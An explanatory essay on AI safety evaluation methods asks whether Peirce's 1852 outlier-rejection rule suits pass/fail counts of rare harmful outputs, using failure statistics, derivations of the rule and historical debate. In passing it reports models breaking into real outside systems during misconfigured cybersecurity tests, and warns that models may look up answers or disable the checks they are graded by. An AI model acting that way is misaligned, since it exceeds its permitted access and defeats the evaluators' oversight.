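# Should Peirce's outlier-rejection rule be applied to rare-failure counts in AI safety evaluations?

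## What safety evaluations count, and what makes an observation an outlier

Peirce's rule is a statistical procedure for deciding which measurements in a series are far enough from the average to discard. Benjamin Peirce, an American mathematician and astronomer, published it in 1852. Anscombe (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, calls it the first attempt to base such a decision on probability. The analyst first picks one or more suspicious observations. According to MathWorld, an online mathematics reference, the analyst then compares how likely the whole set of deviations is with how likely it would be if those observations were treated as abnormal. Astronomers still use the rule. For example, *Detection of radiation pressure acting on 2009 BD* (2011), a study of a small asteroid, has an appendix on it.

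Suppose an evaluator runs an AI model through a safety test 60 times, and in 7 runs the model does what the test was built to detect, such as giving instructions for making a poison gas. The evaluator records those runs as 1 and the other 53 as 0, then applies Peirce's rule, which discards all seven ones. The measured failure rate drops from 11.7% to zero. Whether anyone should do this depends on what the ones and zeros stand for, and on what it means to call an observation extreme.

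### The parts of a safety evaluation

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an evaluation as a test that gives an AI system an input and then applies grading logic to its output. A safety evaluation looks for harmful or unwanted behaviour. A run (Anthropic calls it a "trial") is one attempt at one test scenario, and the transcript is the full record of that run. A grader, which can be code, another AI model or a person, decides whether the run was a failure. Code is fast and reproducible but may misgrade an answer that takes an unexpected form. A model can handle free text but may give different grades to the same text, and its grades need checking against people's. A person is slow and expensive. The failure count is the number of runs graded as failures, and dividing it by the total number of runs gives an estimate of the failure rate.

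*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, makes a related distinction between capability and propensity evaluations. Capability evaluations measure how well a model performs a task, and propensity evaluations measure how likely it is to behave in a certain way. Failure counts mostly belong to the second kind. The guide also recommends fitting the statistic to the purpose, such as mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. That advice fits poorly with Peirce's rule, which is meant to protect a mean.

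Failures are often rare because developers train their models to avoid them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. When each model gave only its most predictable answer, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it produced at least one harmful answer for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

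Such failures matter because of the scale of use. Angell and colleagues point out that if a model receives a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the developer should expect about one harmful answer a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the typical evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day for deployed models. Running more tests quickly gets expensive. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, report that directly measuring failure probabilities near one in 100,000 can take hundreds of thousands of runs. An evaluator who sees a handful of failures in an affordable test therefore has very little other evidence about them.

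### Means, residuals and the bell curve

Peirce's rule was developed for measurements on a continuous scale, and its terms are easiest to explain with an example of that kind. Suppose five people have heights of 165, 168, 170, 172 and 175 centimetres. Their mean, or average, is 170. Each person's residual is the difference between their height and the mean: −5, −2, 0, 2 and 5. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the average squared residual, which here is about 3.4 centimetres. If someone writes 272 in place of 172, the mean jumps to 190, which is taller than four of the five people. Rejection rules are meant to prevent one bad entry from distorting the average in this way.

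To decide whether a residual is too large, an analyst needs an estimate of how often large residuals occur by chance. The Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, provides one. It describes errors that build up from many small independent causes, and its tails (the rare, extreme ends) thin out very fast. About 1 observation in 22 falls more than two standard deviations from the mean, about 1 in 370 more than three, and fewer than one in a million more than five. If the errors follow this curve, a reading five standard deviations out in a set of sixty is much more likely to be a mistake than a chance result. Peirce's rule depends on that inference, so it also depends on the errors being Gaussian.

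### Distributions for counts

A single pass/fail run follows a Bernoulli distribution, not a bell curve. Its outcome is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. If a prompt produces a failure 2% of the time, one run of it is a Bernoulli trial with *p* = 0.02. For a fixed prompt, Jones and colleagues call *p* the elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can take any value between 0 and 1, even though each run's outcome is either 0 or 1.

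The binomial distribution describes the number of failures in *N* independent runs that share the same *p*. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so an evaluator who runs that 2% prompt 60 times still has about a 30% chance of seeing none. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the binomial to put a confidence interval around the probability of a harmful output. If the sample contains no harmful outputs, the interval starts at zero but still includes positive probabilities. By the same method, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate after 60 runs without a failure is 0 to 6%.

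When an event is rare but has very many chances to occur, the Poisson distribution approximates the binomial well, and its only parameter is the expected count *Np*. With a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million probability of failure on each, the expected count is 1 per day. About 37% of days then have no failures, and about one day in twelve has three or more. A day with three failures can therefore follow a run of days with few or none even if the model has not changed.

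### Three sources of variability

Anscombe, a statistician writing about a century after Peirce, used a survey of employees' heights to illustrate three reasons why observations differ.

Inherent variability is the spread that would remain if every measurement were perfect. People differ in height, for example, and a surveyor cannot reduce that spread without changing the population. Statisticians often call this spread "error" because it makes the estimate of the mean less certain, though Anscombe thought the name misleading. In an evaluation, inherent variability is the variation in the model's own behaviour. A model generates its answers partly at random, so the same prompt under the same settings can pass on one run and fail on the next. Prompts also differ a great deal. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested the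 model Gemma 3n E4B on 5,694 prompts, first with five runs each and then, separately, with 150. The share of unsafe responses was 0.63% both times. But the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe response rose from 84 to 290 (about 5% of all prompts), and 214 of those 290 had produced none in the five-run test. A model with low and uneven failure probabilities would produce this pattern even if the test had no faults.

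Measurement error is error in using the instrument, and Anscombe also included arithmetic mistakes. In an evaluation, the instrument is the grader. Broadwater and Broadwater had one author score 200 responses without seeing the automated grader's labels, and the human and the grader agreed on 80.0% of them. The human disagreed with about 19% of the grader's failure labels, and the grader missed about 24% of the failures that the human found. Only one person scored the responses, so some of the disagreement may be due to that person's mistakes.

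Grader errors matter more as real failures get rarer. If a grader wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, drawing 10,000 harmless answers to a request would still produce at least one flag about 63% of the time. This is a reason to treat the 74.0% that Angell and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B with some care. Their much lower figure for Olmo-3-7B, from the same grader, suggests that false flags were rarer than one in 10,000, at least on Olmo's answers.

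Execution error covers any other gap between what the investigator meant to do and what happened, such as measuring someone who does not work at the firm or choosing a biased sample. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, which tests AI models on computer tasks. The audit found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the grading code checked only one location. A model could therefore write a correct script and still fail because it saved the script elsewhere. The International Network warns that models may find the answers online or disable the checks they are supposed to pass, and that a faulty set-up may leave the evaluator testing a degraded version of the model.

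These sources can overlap in a single run, which Anscombe's survey of heights gives little reason to expect. In four sets of cybersecurity tests that Anthropic investigated, a misconfiguration gave models internet access although their prompts stated that they had none, and the models broke into real outside systems. The break-ins resulted from both the faulty set-up and the models' own behaviour.

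### Outlier and spurious observation

*What are outliers in the data?*, a page in the engineering statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, defines an outlier as a value abnormally far from the rest of a random sample, and leaves the analyst to decide what counts as abnormal. The standards body ASTM similarly defines it as an extreme observation that appears to deviate markedly from the rest of its sample. Both definitions concern size and distance, and neither mentions what caused the observation.

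Anscombe called an observation spurious if an abnormally large measurement or execution error had affected it. An outlier may be spurious, like the height of 272 centimetres, or genuine, like the height of a very tall employee. If the investigator could be sure that a large, uncorrectable error had produced the outlier, Anscombe thought it right to discard the observation and all memory of it, because the act of observation had failed. If the outlier reflected the population itself, the investigator might still leave it out of a calculation based on least squares (the standard method behind ordinary averages), but "the observation should not be forgotten", and an honest summary would report it alongside the rest.

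A result can also be spurious without being an outlier. When a grader passes a run that was really a failure, the result is a 0 among many other 0s, so no rule that works by distance from the mean can find it. In Broadwater and Broadwater's check of 200 responses, the percentages imply about 23 missed failures and 17 false flags, so the errors that such a rule cannot find were, if anything, more common.

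For Anscombe, whether an observation was spurious was usually "a matter of conjecture", since nobody could go back and inspect the moment of measurement. Evaluators who have kept the transcript can often find out, because they can read what the model did and what the grader was given, and check whether the test ran as planned. The International Network advises them to keep full logs and to read transcripts, particularly those of failed or anomalous runs. People can still disagree about whether an answer was harmful, but an evaluator seldom has to infer the cause of a failure from its distance to the mean alone.

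### Where opinions divide

A search of preprints and the wider web found no published proposal to apply Peirce's rule to safety evaluations. The most similar method in AI evaluation is probably the one in *Fantastic Bugs* (2025), which flags benchmark questions whose statistics fall outside an expected range. Human experts reviewed the flagged questions from nine benchmarks and found evident flaws in up to 84% of them. But the method looks for bad questions, and it leaves the decision about each one to a person.

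Positions on extreme observations come from the older statistical debate and from current evaluation practice. One is that a routine rejection rule is worthwhile because it protects the average from gross errors while losing only a little precision in ordinary data. Another is that an analyst may exclude a result, however extreme, only after finding the fault that invalidated it. Jones and colleagues work from a third, that evaluators should measure the extremes because much of the risk in deployment comes from the few prompts most likely to produce the behaviour being tested. These positions differ on whether a rule built on the Gaussian distribution fits counts of failures, and on whether an extreme result in a safety evaluation is an error or something the model really does.

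## How Peirce's rule decides which observations to discard

Peirce's rule compares two explanations of the data. In the first, every observation comes from a single Gaussian distribution. In the second, the suspicious observations are abnormal and the rest come from a narrower Gaussian. *Peirce's criterion for the elimination of suspect experimental data* (Ross, 2003) quotes the principle Peirce used to choose between them. The analyst calculates the probability of the whole set of errors with the doubtful observations retained, then the probability with them rejected, and multiplies the second by the probability of making "so many, and no more, abnormal observations". Under Peirce's principle, the analyst should reject the doubtful observations if the first probability is smaller than this product.

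Dropping the worst readings nearly always improves the fit to the rest, because a narrow curve fits eight close readings more tightly than a wide curve fits ten scattered ones. Peirce's rule therefore multiplies by an extra factor that penalizes each observation declared abnormal.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose an analyst has *N* observations, *n* of them doubtful, and has fitted *m* unknown quantities to the data. If the analyst has only taken an average, *m* is 1. Let σ be the standard deviation of all *N* residuals. Its square is the sum of squared residuals divided by *N* − *m* rather than *N*, the usual correction for estimating the mean from the same data, so the squared residuals add up to (*N* − *m*)σ². The analyst then looks for *x*, the distance from the mean, in standard deviations, at which the two explanations are equally probable.

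Start with what rejection does to the spread. If each of the *n* doubtful observations lies exactly *x* standard deviations from the mean, together they contribute *nx*²σ² to the sum of squares. The remaining (*N* − *m* − *nx*²)σ² belongs to the other *N* − *n* observations, and dividing it by *N* − *m* − *n* gives their squared standard deviation. So if *L* is the standard deviation after rejection divided by the standard deviation before it,

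*L*² = (*N* − *m* − *nx*²) / (*N* − *m* − *n*).

Now suppose the analyst keeps every observation. The Gaussian law gives a residual *d* a probability proportional to (1/σ) exp(−*d*²/2σ²). The product over the *N* − *n* ordinary observations is σ^−(*N* − *n*) · exp(−(*N* − *m* − *nx*²)/2), apart from constants that later cancel. Each doubtful observation contributes a factor of erfc(*x*/√2), the chance that a Gaussian reading falls at least *x* standard deviations from the mean in either direction, where erfc is the complementary error function.

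If the analyst rejects the doubtful observations, the other *N* − *n* follow a narrower Gaussian with standard deviation *L*σ. By the same multiplication, their probability is proportional to (*L*σ)^−(*N* − *n*) · exp(−(*N* − *m* − *n*)/2). Peirce's rule multiplies this by the probability that these *n* observations are abnormal and the others are not, which is *q*^*n* · (1 − *q*)^(*N* − *n*) if each observation has a chance *q* of being abnormal. Because *q* is unknown, the rule uses *n*/*N*, the value that makes this probability largest.

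Setting the two products equal, cancelling σ and collecting the exponentials gives the threshold equation:

*L*^(*N* − *n*) · *R*^*n* = *n*^*n* · (*N* − *n*)^(*N* − *n*) / *N*^*N*,

where *R* = exp((*x*² − 1)/2) · erfc(*x*/√2).

The factor *L*^(*N* − *n*) reflects how much better the narrower curve fits the ordinary observations. It shrinks as the doubtful observations move outwards, which favours rejection. In *R*, the erfc term is the chance of a residual as large as the doubtful ones. The exponential partly offsets that term in favour of the wide curve, because the ordinary residuals are small relative to its larger standard deviation. The right-hand side is the probability of having exactly those *n* abnormal observations. The analyst rejects the doubtful observations when their residuals lie beyond *x*, because the left side is then smaller than the right.

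No rearrangement of the equations isolates *x*, so a computer finds it by repeated calculation. NAG's *G07GAF*, the documentation for a routine in a commercial numerical library, describes starting with *R* = 0.2, calculating *L*, then *x*, then a new *R*, and repeating these steps until *x* stops changing. Peirce's own method of calculation was cumbersome, according to Ross, and the astronomer B. A. Gould published tables in 1855 to spare others the work.

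For ten readings with one doubtful value and only a mean fitted, Ross's table gives *x* = 1.878, which satisfies the equation. Here *x*² is 3.527, so *L*² = (10 − 1 − 3.527)/8 = 0.684, and *L*⁹ is 0.181. A Gaussian reading falls at least 1.878 standard deviations from the mean 6.04% of the time, and multiplying that by exp(1.263), or 3.54, gives *R* = 0.214. The left side is therefore 0.181 × 0.214 = 0.0387, which matches the right side, 9⁹/10¹⁰.

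Ross's table uses R for the threshold, which is called *x* here. The *R* in the equations above is a different quantity. For ten readings and one doubtful value, Ross's R is 1.878 and the *R* in the equations is 0.214.

### Ten pressure readings

Ross works through an example with ten pressure measurements taken at one setting. From lowest to highest, in kilopascals, they are 89.0, 90.0, 98.1, 99.0, 100.2, 101.2, 101.5, 102.0, 102.0 and 103.0. The two lowest look suspicious. The mean of all ten is 98.6 and the standard deviation is 5.02.

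In round one, the analyst assumes that one observation is doubtful. The threshold is 1.878 standard deviations, or 1.878 × 5.02 = 9.43 kPa. The analyst rejects the reading of 89.0, which is 9.60 from the mean, and keeps the reading of 90.0, which is 8.60 from the mean.

Because round one removed a reading, the analyst next assumes two doubtful observations. The mean, standard deviation and count of ten stay the same, but the threshold falls to 1.570 standard deviations, or 7.88 kPa, so the analyst also discards the 90.0 kPa reading. In round three, the threshold is 1.380 standard deviations, or 6.93 kPa. The most distant remaining reading, 103.0 kPa, is 4.4 kPa from the mean, so the process stops.

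The analyst then recalculates from the eight readings left. The mean rises from 98.6 to 100.9 and the standard deviation falls from 5.02 to 1.66. The standard error of the mean (the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of readings) drops from about 1.6 to about 0.6, so the pressure estimate appears almost three times as precise. The gain is real if the two low readings were mistakes, but if the pressure did dip twice, the new standard error is too small. The calculation is the same in both cases, and Ross recommends the procedure whether or not the cause was an equipment glitch.

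### Chauvenet's simpler rule

William Chauvenet, another American astronomer, reproduced Peirce's argument in an 1863 textbook and added a shorter rule of his own. In this rule, described in Weisstein's *Chauvenet's Criterion*, an analyst multiplies the number of observations by the Gaussian probability of a residual at least as large as the suspicious one, and rejects the observation if the product is below one half. The product is the number of residuals at least that large expected by chance.

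For ten observations, Chauvenet's rule discards a reading only if the probability of a deviation at least that large is below 0.05, which puts the limit at 1.96 standard deviations from the mean. In Ross's example, that is 9.84 kPa. The readings 89.0 and 90.0 are 9.60 and 8.60 kPa from the mean, so the rule keeps both and the mean stays at 98.6 kPa. A clean set of ten should contain about 0.56 readings at least as far out as 89.0, just above the 0.5 below which the rule would discard it.

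This difference depends on which divisor the analyst uses for the standard deviation. Dardis (2012) runs both rules on the same ten readings in *Peirce-package*, a statistical software manual, and reports that each removes two. Dividing the sum of squares by 10 instead of 9 would be enough to explain the disagreement with Ross. The standard deviation becomes 4.76 and Chauvenet's limit falls to 9.33, so Chauvenet's rule rejects 89.0. Recalculating from the other nine readings then removes 90.0. Peirce's rule rejects both readings with either divisor.

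Ross prefers Peirce's rule partly because the one half in Chauvenet's rule is arbitrary, and quotes Chauvenet's view that Peirce's formula handles several doubtful observations with less trouble. Peirce's rule avoids choosing a cutoff by hand, but it has arbitrary features too. It estimates the frequency of abnormal observations from the number the analyst has just proposed to reject, even if long experience with the instrument suggests that they are much rarer. It also has no error law for abnormal observations. It treats them as certain to land beyond the threshold, so calling an observation abnormal requires no explanation of its size. Anscombe thought that every published rejection rule "from Peirce's onwards" had an unexplained starting point that its author presented as the obvious one.

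Peirce's and Chauvenet's rules differ less in practice than Ross's example suggests. The table compares some of Ross's thresholds for Peirce's rule with Chauvenet's limits for the same numbers of observations, all in standard deviations from the mean.

| Observations (*N*) | Peirce, *n* = 1 | Peirce, *n* = 2 | Peirce, *n* = 3 | Chauvenet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.509 | 1.200 | – | 1.645 |
| 10 | 1.878 | 1.570 | 1.380 | 1.960 |
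| 20 | 2.209 | 1.914 | 1.732 | 2.241 |
| 35 | 2.450 | 2.172 | 1.998 | 2.450 |
| 60 | 2.663 | 2.401 | 2.237 | 2.638 |

With one doubtful observation, Peirce's rule is stricter than Chauvenet's in small sets, equally strict at about 35 observations, and slightly more lenient in larger sets. The rules differ more in later rounds, where Peirce's threshold drops considerably.

### Why the threshold falls

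The threshold for two doubtful observations is the distance from the mean at which two readings, both that far out, would be better explained as abnormal. It is lower than the threshold for one because two distant readings are jointly much less probable than one. In a set of ten, a single doubtful reading is exactly on the borderline at 1.878 standard deviations from the mean. If two readings both lay that far out, the equations would favour rejecting the pair by about 25 to 1.

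Arithmetic gives another reason to lower the threshold as the number of doubtful observations grows, because those observations are included in the standard deviation used to judge them. In a set of ten with only a mean fitted, the squared residuals add up to 9σ², so one reading can never lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, and two readings can never both lie more than 2.12 standard deviations from it. A fixed threshold would therefore become hard or impossible to reach as the number of outliers grew.

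Several outliers can inflate the standard deviation and so hide one another, which statisticians call masking. Maples, Reichart and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Chauvenet Outlier Rejection*, criticize Chauvenet's rule and astronomers' common practice of clipping data at a fixed number of standard deviations for this reason. Both depend on a mean and standard deviation that the outliers have already contaminated. Peirce's rule starts from the same mean and standard deviation, but Weisstein, in *Peirce's Criterion*, describes it as less prone to masking than a one-at-a-time rule because it sets the threshold jointly for all the proposed rejections.

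That advantage partly depends on the order of the rounds. NAG and Ross both begin with one doubtful observation and move to two only after finding one. Since the threshold for one is the highest, this order protects ordinary readings that an analyst who began by supposing five outliers might discard. It also means that two outliers can still mask each other in round one. Suppose Ross's reading of 89.0 had been 90.0, the same as the other low reading. The mean would be 98.7, the standard deviation 4.81, and the limit for one doubtful observation 9.04 kPa. Both low readings would be 8.7 from the mean, so round one would reject neither and the procedure would end with all ten readings retained. An analyst who began with two doubtful observations would reject both, because the limit would be 7.56. Raising one reading by one kilopascal therefore changes the procedure's final average from 100.9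 to 98.7.

NAG also applies its routine to the example in Peirce's original paper, fifteen observations of the vertical semidiameter of Venus. The routine flags two, with residuals of −1.40 and 1.01. The next largest residual is 0.63.

### What the rule assumes

The derivation multiplies the probabilities of separate readings, which requires independent errors, so that a bad reading does not make its neighbour more likely to be bad. The two low pressures in Ross's example agree to within 1 kPa, which hints that they share a cause. The derivation's formula for a residual's probability also requires errors on a continuous scale, which pass/fail results do not have.

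The derivation also assumes that all the ordinary observations follow one Gaussian distribution, with a single mean and standard deviation. The whole factor *R* depends on this assumption, because erfc(*x*/√2) is the probability that a Gaussian residual exceeds *x* standard deviations in either direction. If the real errors have heavier tails, large residuals are more common than this probability implies, and the rule rejects too many of them.

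In *On the Theory of Errors of Observations*, Charles Sanders Peirce defended the rule devised by his father, Benjamin Peirce, but he saw no reason to expect the errors in a chemical analysis to follow the Gaussian law. Such an analysis, he pointed out, usually has only two or three leading causes of error rather than a great many small ones, and a chemist who spills a drop loses the whole drop at once. He recommended finding the real law by measuring a known quantity many times.

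Finally, the rule assumes that the analyst wants an average. Anscombe limited his discussion of rejection rules to observations made mainly to estimate a mean or something similar, and set aside those made mainly to measure spread. An analyst who wants to know how far readings scatter, or how bad the worst of them are, would discard the most relevant data by applying the rule.

NAG's documentation warns that the formula for *L* subtracts the squares of the rejected residuals as if nothing else changed, but removing observations also moves the mean, and with it every other residual. In Ross's example, the subtraction gives a standard deviation of 2.94 after both rejections, but the actual value is 1.66. The documentation notes that the problem can be worse when the analyst has fitted a line, because dropping an outlier may tilt the line and change the residuals greatly.

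### How often the rule rejects good data

Even if all these assumptions hold, the rule discards sound observations quite often. Anscombe estimated that, on a clean sample from a single Gaussian distribution, Peirce's and Chauvenet's rules each reject something "as often as not, very roughly". For samples of size *N*, that is about one observation in every 2*N*. He contrasted them with T. W. Wright's 1884 rule, which rejects anything more than 3.37 standard deviations from the mean. Wright's rule discards about one good observation in a thousand, almost regardless of sample size.

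Anscombe's figure is a little high for small sets in which the analyst estimates the standard deviation from the same data. For ten clean Gaussian readings, the chance that at least one lies beyond Peirce's first threshold is about 37%, compared with about 27% for Chauvenet's limit. For sixty readings, the chance under Peirce's rule is a little under a third. These rates are still high, and each rejection alters the average of a set that had no faulty readings.

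One false rejection can also lead to another. After the analyst removes one reading from a set of ten, the threshold drops to 1.570 standard deviations. About 12% of Gaussian readings fall farther from the mean than that, so a clean set of ten typically has about one.

The statistician Donald Wheeler advises against both rules for this reason in *Some Outlier Tests, Part 1* (2020). He writes, in passages reproduced in the Entropic Thoughts blog post *Outlier Detection*, that when Peirce's rule looks for more than one outlier, "everything begins to look like an outlier". With a single suspect, the false-alarm rate is so high that a flagged reading may well be sound. The second part of the series, *Some Outlier Tests* (Wheeler, 2021), covers tests that keep the overall false-alarm rate fixed however many values the analyst examines, including Grubbs's test. At the usual 5% rate, the limit in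 Grubbs's test for ten readings is 2.29 standard deviations, so it would retain both of Ross's low pressures. They could still be mistakes, because a stricter standard for rejection misses more real mistakes, and Grubbs's test for a single outlier is open to masking, in which one outlier hides another.

### C. S. Peirce's timing experiments

Those rates assume Gaussian errors. C. S. Peirce tested that assumption in 1872 on the kind of work for which astronomers used his father's rule. He worked for the United States Coast Survey, whose observers pressed a key to time events such as the reappearance of a star from behind the moon. He doubted that a symmetrical distribution would fit their errors, because an observer cannot press the key before the star appears but can press it much too late.

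C. S. Peirce hired a young man of about 18 with no experience of observing and had him press a telegraph key when he heard a sharp sound like a rap. A Hipp chronoscope, a clockwork timer, recorded each delay in thousandths of a second. The young man made about 500 responses a day for 24 days. Peirce plotted each day's results and concluded that, after the first two or three days, the curve differed very little from the Gaussian.

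His method could hardly have shown a problem in the tails. Before plotting, he smoothed the counts by adding neighbouring values together eight times, and then he drew an average curve by eye. In a Gaussian set of 500 readings, only about one lies more than 3.1 standard deviations from the mean. On a smoothed plot, it is very hard to tell one such reading from five or six.

Wilson and Hilferty (1929), in *Note on C. S. Peirce's Experimental Discussion of the Law of Errors*, re-examined the original numbers. An average of 5.6 readings a day lay more than 3.1 standard deviations from the mean, compared with the one that the Gaussian law predicts. Only one day had fewer than three. The largest error in the series was more than 15 standard deviations from the mean, which a Gaussian process would practically never produce. Every day also had more readings within a quarter of a standard deviation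 of the mean than the Gaussian law predicts, by between 4% and 94%. Most of the large errors were late responses, as C. S. Peirce had feared. From the asymmetry and heavy tails, Wilson and Hilferty concluded that none of the 24 days could be a random sample from a Gaussian distribution.

Koenker (2009), in *The median is the message*, also found normality implausible for the same data and the median an attractive alternative to the mean. Koenker reports that in the 1920s a student of the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet got a better fit with the double exponential, a distribution with a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian. It fits the extremes well, since with the same standard deviation it puts about six readings in 500 beyond 3.1 standard deviations, close to the 5.6 that Wilson and Hilferty counted. They fitted curves from another family, which also had heavy tails.

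The choice of distribution affects whether it is worth rejecting outliers in order to use the mean. Under the Gaussian law the median is about 25% less precise than the mean. In these data, Wilson and Hilferty found the median more precise on 13 days, less precise on 9 and equally precise on 2. An analyst who used the median would have lost little or no precision and would have had much less need to reject observations.

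The readings also failed the requirement that they follow a single law with one mean. The young man's average delay fell over the first few days, rose until the seventeenth day and then fell again. If each day had been a sample from the same distribution, the daily means should have varied by about 1.7 thousandths of a second. They varied far more than that, even in the second half of the series, when the observer had settled down.

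Astronomical errors sometimes look Gaussian. C. S. Peirce's report reprints a table of 470 errors that the eighteenth-century astronomer James Bradley made in observing the stars Sirius and Procyon. The counts follow the Gaussian prediction closely, and only the most extreme class is slightly high, with eight errors where the law predicts five. But Mukhopadhyay (2021), in *Abductive Inference and C. S. Peirce*, regards non-Gaussian errors as the norm in scientific measurement, because it is hard to control every factor in a complex process. He finds it startling that even one person, using one instrument for one simple task, produced such irregular data.

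Peirce's rule depends entirely on the tail of the distribution, so a good fit near the centre is not enough. With 500 readings, the threshold is about 3.36 standard deviations in round one and 3.03 in round three. On an average day of the timing experiments, the rule would therefore probably discard most or all of the five or six readings beyond 3.1 standard deviations. A few readings that far out, such as the one beyond 15 standard deviations, may have been blunders, but most were probably ordinary slow responses, because an excess of large errors appeared on nearly every day of the series.

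## The case for protecting an average from extreme observations

The mistyped height of 272 centimetres spoiled an average of five heights, and one wrong entry can also spoil the average of a larger set. *Robust Statistics* (Analytical Methods Committee of the Royal Society of Chemistry, 1989) gives a real case, 24 measurements of the copper in wholemeal flour. In micrograms per gram, 23 of them lie between 2.2 and 5.28, and the other is 28.95, which looks like 2.895 with a slipped decimal point. Recording 28.95 instead of 2.895 raises the mean from 3.19 to 4.28, higher than 22 of the 24 readings, and raises the variance (the square of the standard deviation) from 0.46 to 28.1. If the decimal point had slipped one place further, the mean would have been 15.1.

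Hardly anyone would keep 28.95 in the average. Anscombe noticed that even writers who condemned all rejection tended to make an exception for obviously incorrect readings. So the practical disagreement is about where to draw the line. An analyst who decides case by case can drop readings that spoil a favoured result while keeping others just as far out. A rule fixed in advance removes that freedom. It also suits people who did not make the observations, such as the "computers" (people employed to calculate) for whom Wright offered his 1884 limit of 3.37 standard deviations. The German astronomer Bessel also wanted to remove arbitrariness, but did so by keeping every observation.

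This benefit depends on choosing the rule before seeing the data. An analyst who chose between Peirce's rule and Chauvenet's after seeing Ross's ten pressure readings could report an average of either 100.9 or 98.6 kPa.

### The Coast Survey and the modulus of carelessness

According to Stigler (1978), in *Mathematical Statistics in the Early States*, all the clerks at the United States Coast Survey applied Peirce's rule consistently between 1852 and 1874. Peirce directed the Survey's longitude work for the first fifteen of those years and ran the whole organization for the rest. The Survey's experience is good evidence that a large office could apply the rule uniformly, but weaker evidence that the rule improved the averages, since the clerks worked for its inventor.

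In 1868, the British astronomer E. J. Stone proposed basing the rejection threshold on the observer's own record. As Cockayne (1962) explains in *Treatment of Outlying Observations*, Stone supposed that a given observer doing a given kind of work makes a gross error once in every *m* observations on average, and called *m* the "modulus of carelessness". The analyst finds the distance from the mean that a Gaussian reading exceeds with probability 1/*m*, and rejects any reading farther out. For an observer who makes a gross error once in 1,000 readings, the threshold is 3.29 standard deviations.

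Stone argued that this rule rejects observations at the correct rate. But rejecting readings at the rate blunders occur does not ensure that the rejected readings are the blunders. If this observer makes about one gross error in 1,000 readings, and those errors are all very large, the rule catches them but also discards about one sound reading in 1,000, so roughly half of its rejections are mistaken. Cockayne also expected problems whenever the estimate of *m* is poor.

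The economist and statistician Edgeworth, in *On Discordant Observations* (1887), thought it could be worth losing some good observations to get rid of serious mistakes. He followed Laplace in judging a method by how serious its errors are as well as how frequent. For example, he considered sums of ten random digits, which average 45 and have a standard deviation of about 9. If the only possible mistake is to add or subtract 100, a sum of 84 must be genuine. Stone's rule would still discard it, because chance produces a deviation that large less than once in 40,000 sums. Edgeworth accepted such losses because they would be very rare.

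Edgeworth corrected one detail of Stone's limit, which is calculated as if the analyst had picked the suspicious reading at random, when it is the most extreme of the set. He illustrated the same mistake with the first 608 digits of π, in which the digit 7 appears unusually rarely. A deviation that large has a probability of about one in 45 for a digit chosen in advance, but about one in five for whichever of the ten digits deviates most. With 60 readings and a modulus of 1,000, Edgeworth's correction raises the limit from 3.29 to about 4.3 standard deviations.

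Unlike Peirce's rule, Stone's rule requires outside knowledge of how often the observer blunders. Edgeworth thought the two rules involved the same probability, and wrote that he could not follow how Peirce obtained a definite value for it.

### Rejection as insurance

Anscombe made the most careful case for routine rejection. Earlier writers had treated a rejection rule as a significance test, a way to decide whether an observation is really abnormal. Anscombe argued that a chemist doing routine analyses already believes that gross errors sometimes happen and wants protection from them. He compared a rejection rule to fire insurance. A householder considers the premium, the protection the policy gives, and the danger of fire, but if the premium is moderate and the protection good, the size of the danger hardly matters.

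The premium is the percentage by which the rule increases the estimate's variance when every observation is sound and Gaussian. The protection is the reduction in mean squared error (the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth) when some observations are spurious. Anscombe considered how often the rule rejects good readings to be "of no more than incidental interest", although this question had preoccupied earlier writers.

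His simplest case has *N* readings of one quantity and a standard deviation σ known from experience. The analyst finds the reading farthest from the mean and discards it if its residual is larger than *C*σ, for some chosen *C*. Discarding a reading with residual *z* moves the mean by *z*/(*N* − 1). In sound Gaussian data, these shifts are independent of the error already in the mean, so their variance adds to the variance of the mean. The premium is then approximately

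*N*/(*N* − 1) · [2*t*φ(*t*) + α], where *t* = *C*√(*N*/(*N* − 1)).

Here φ(*t*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *t*, and α is the chance that a Gaussian reading falls more than *t* standard deviations from the mean. The quantity in square brackets is the fraction of a Gaussian distribution's variance that comes from readings beyond *t*. This fraction shrinks quickly as *t* grows, so protecting the average from extreme readings can sacrifice little precision when the data are Gaussian.

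Now suppose one reading contains an extra error of *b*σ. If the analyst keeps it, the mean squared error of the average is

(σ²/*N*) · (1 + *b*²/*N*).

A rule that always caught the bad reading would reduce this to σ²/(*N* − 1), the variance of an average of the remaining readings.

For a large sample and a premium of 2%, Anscombe's *C* is 3.14. Analysts already accept a loss of about 2% when they round readings to the nearest half of a standard deviation to simplify arithmetic. At this limit, the rule discards about one sound reading in 585. It rejects a reading with an extra error of 3.14σ about half the time, and one with an extra error of 5.1σ about 98% of the time. In a set of 60 readings, keeping one with an extra error of 5.1σ would increase the average's mean squared error by 43%, and keeping one with an extra error of 20σ would multiply it by 7.7. Under the rule, the increase would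 be less than 3% in either case.

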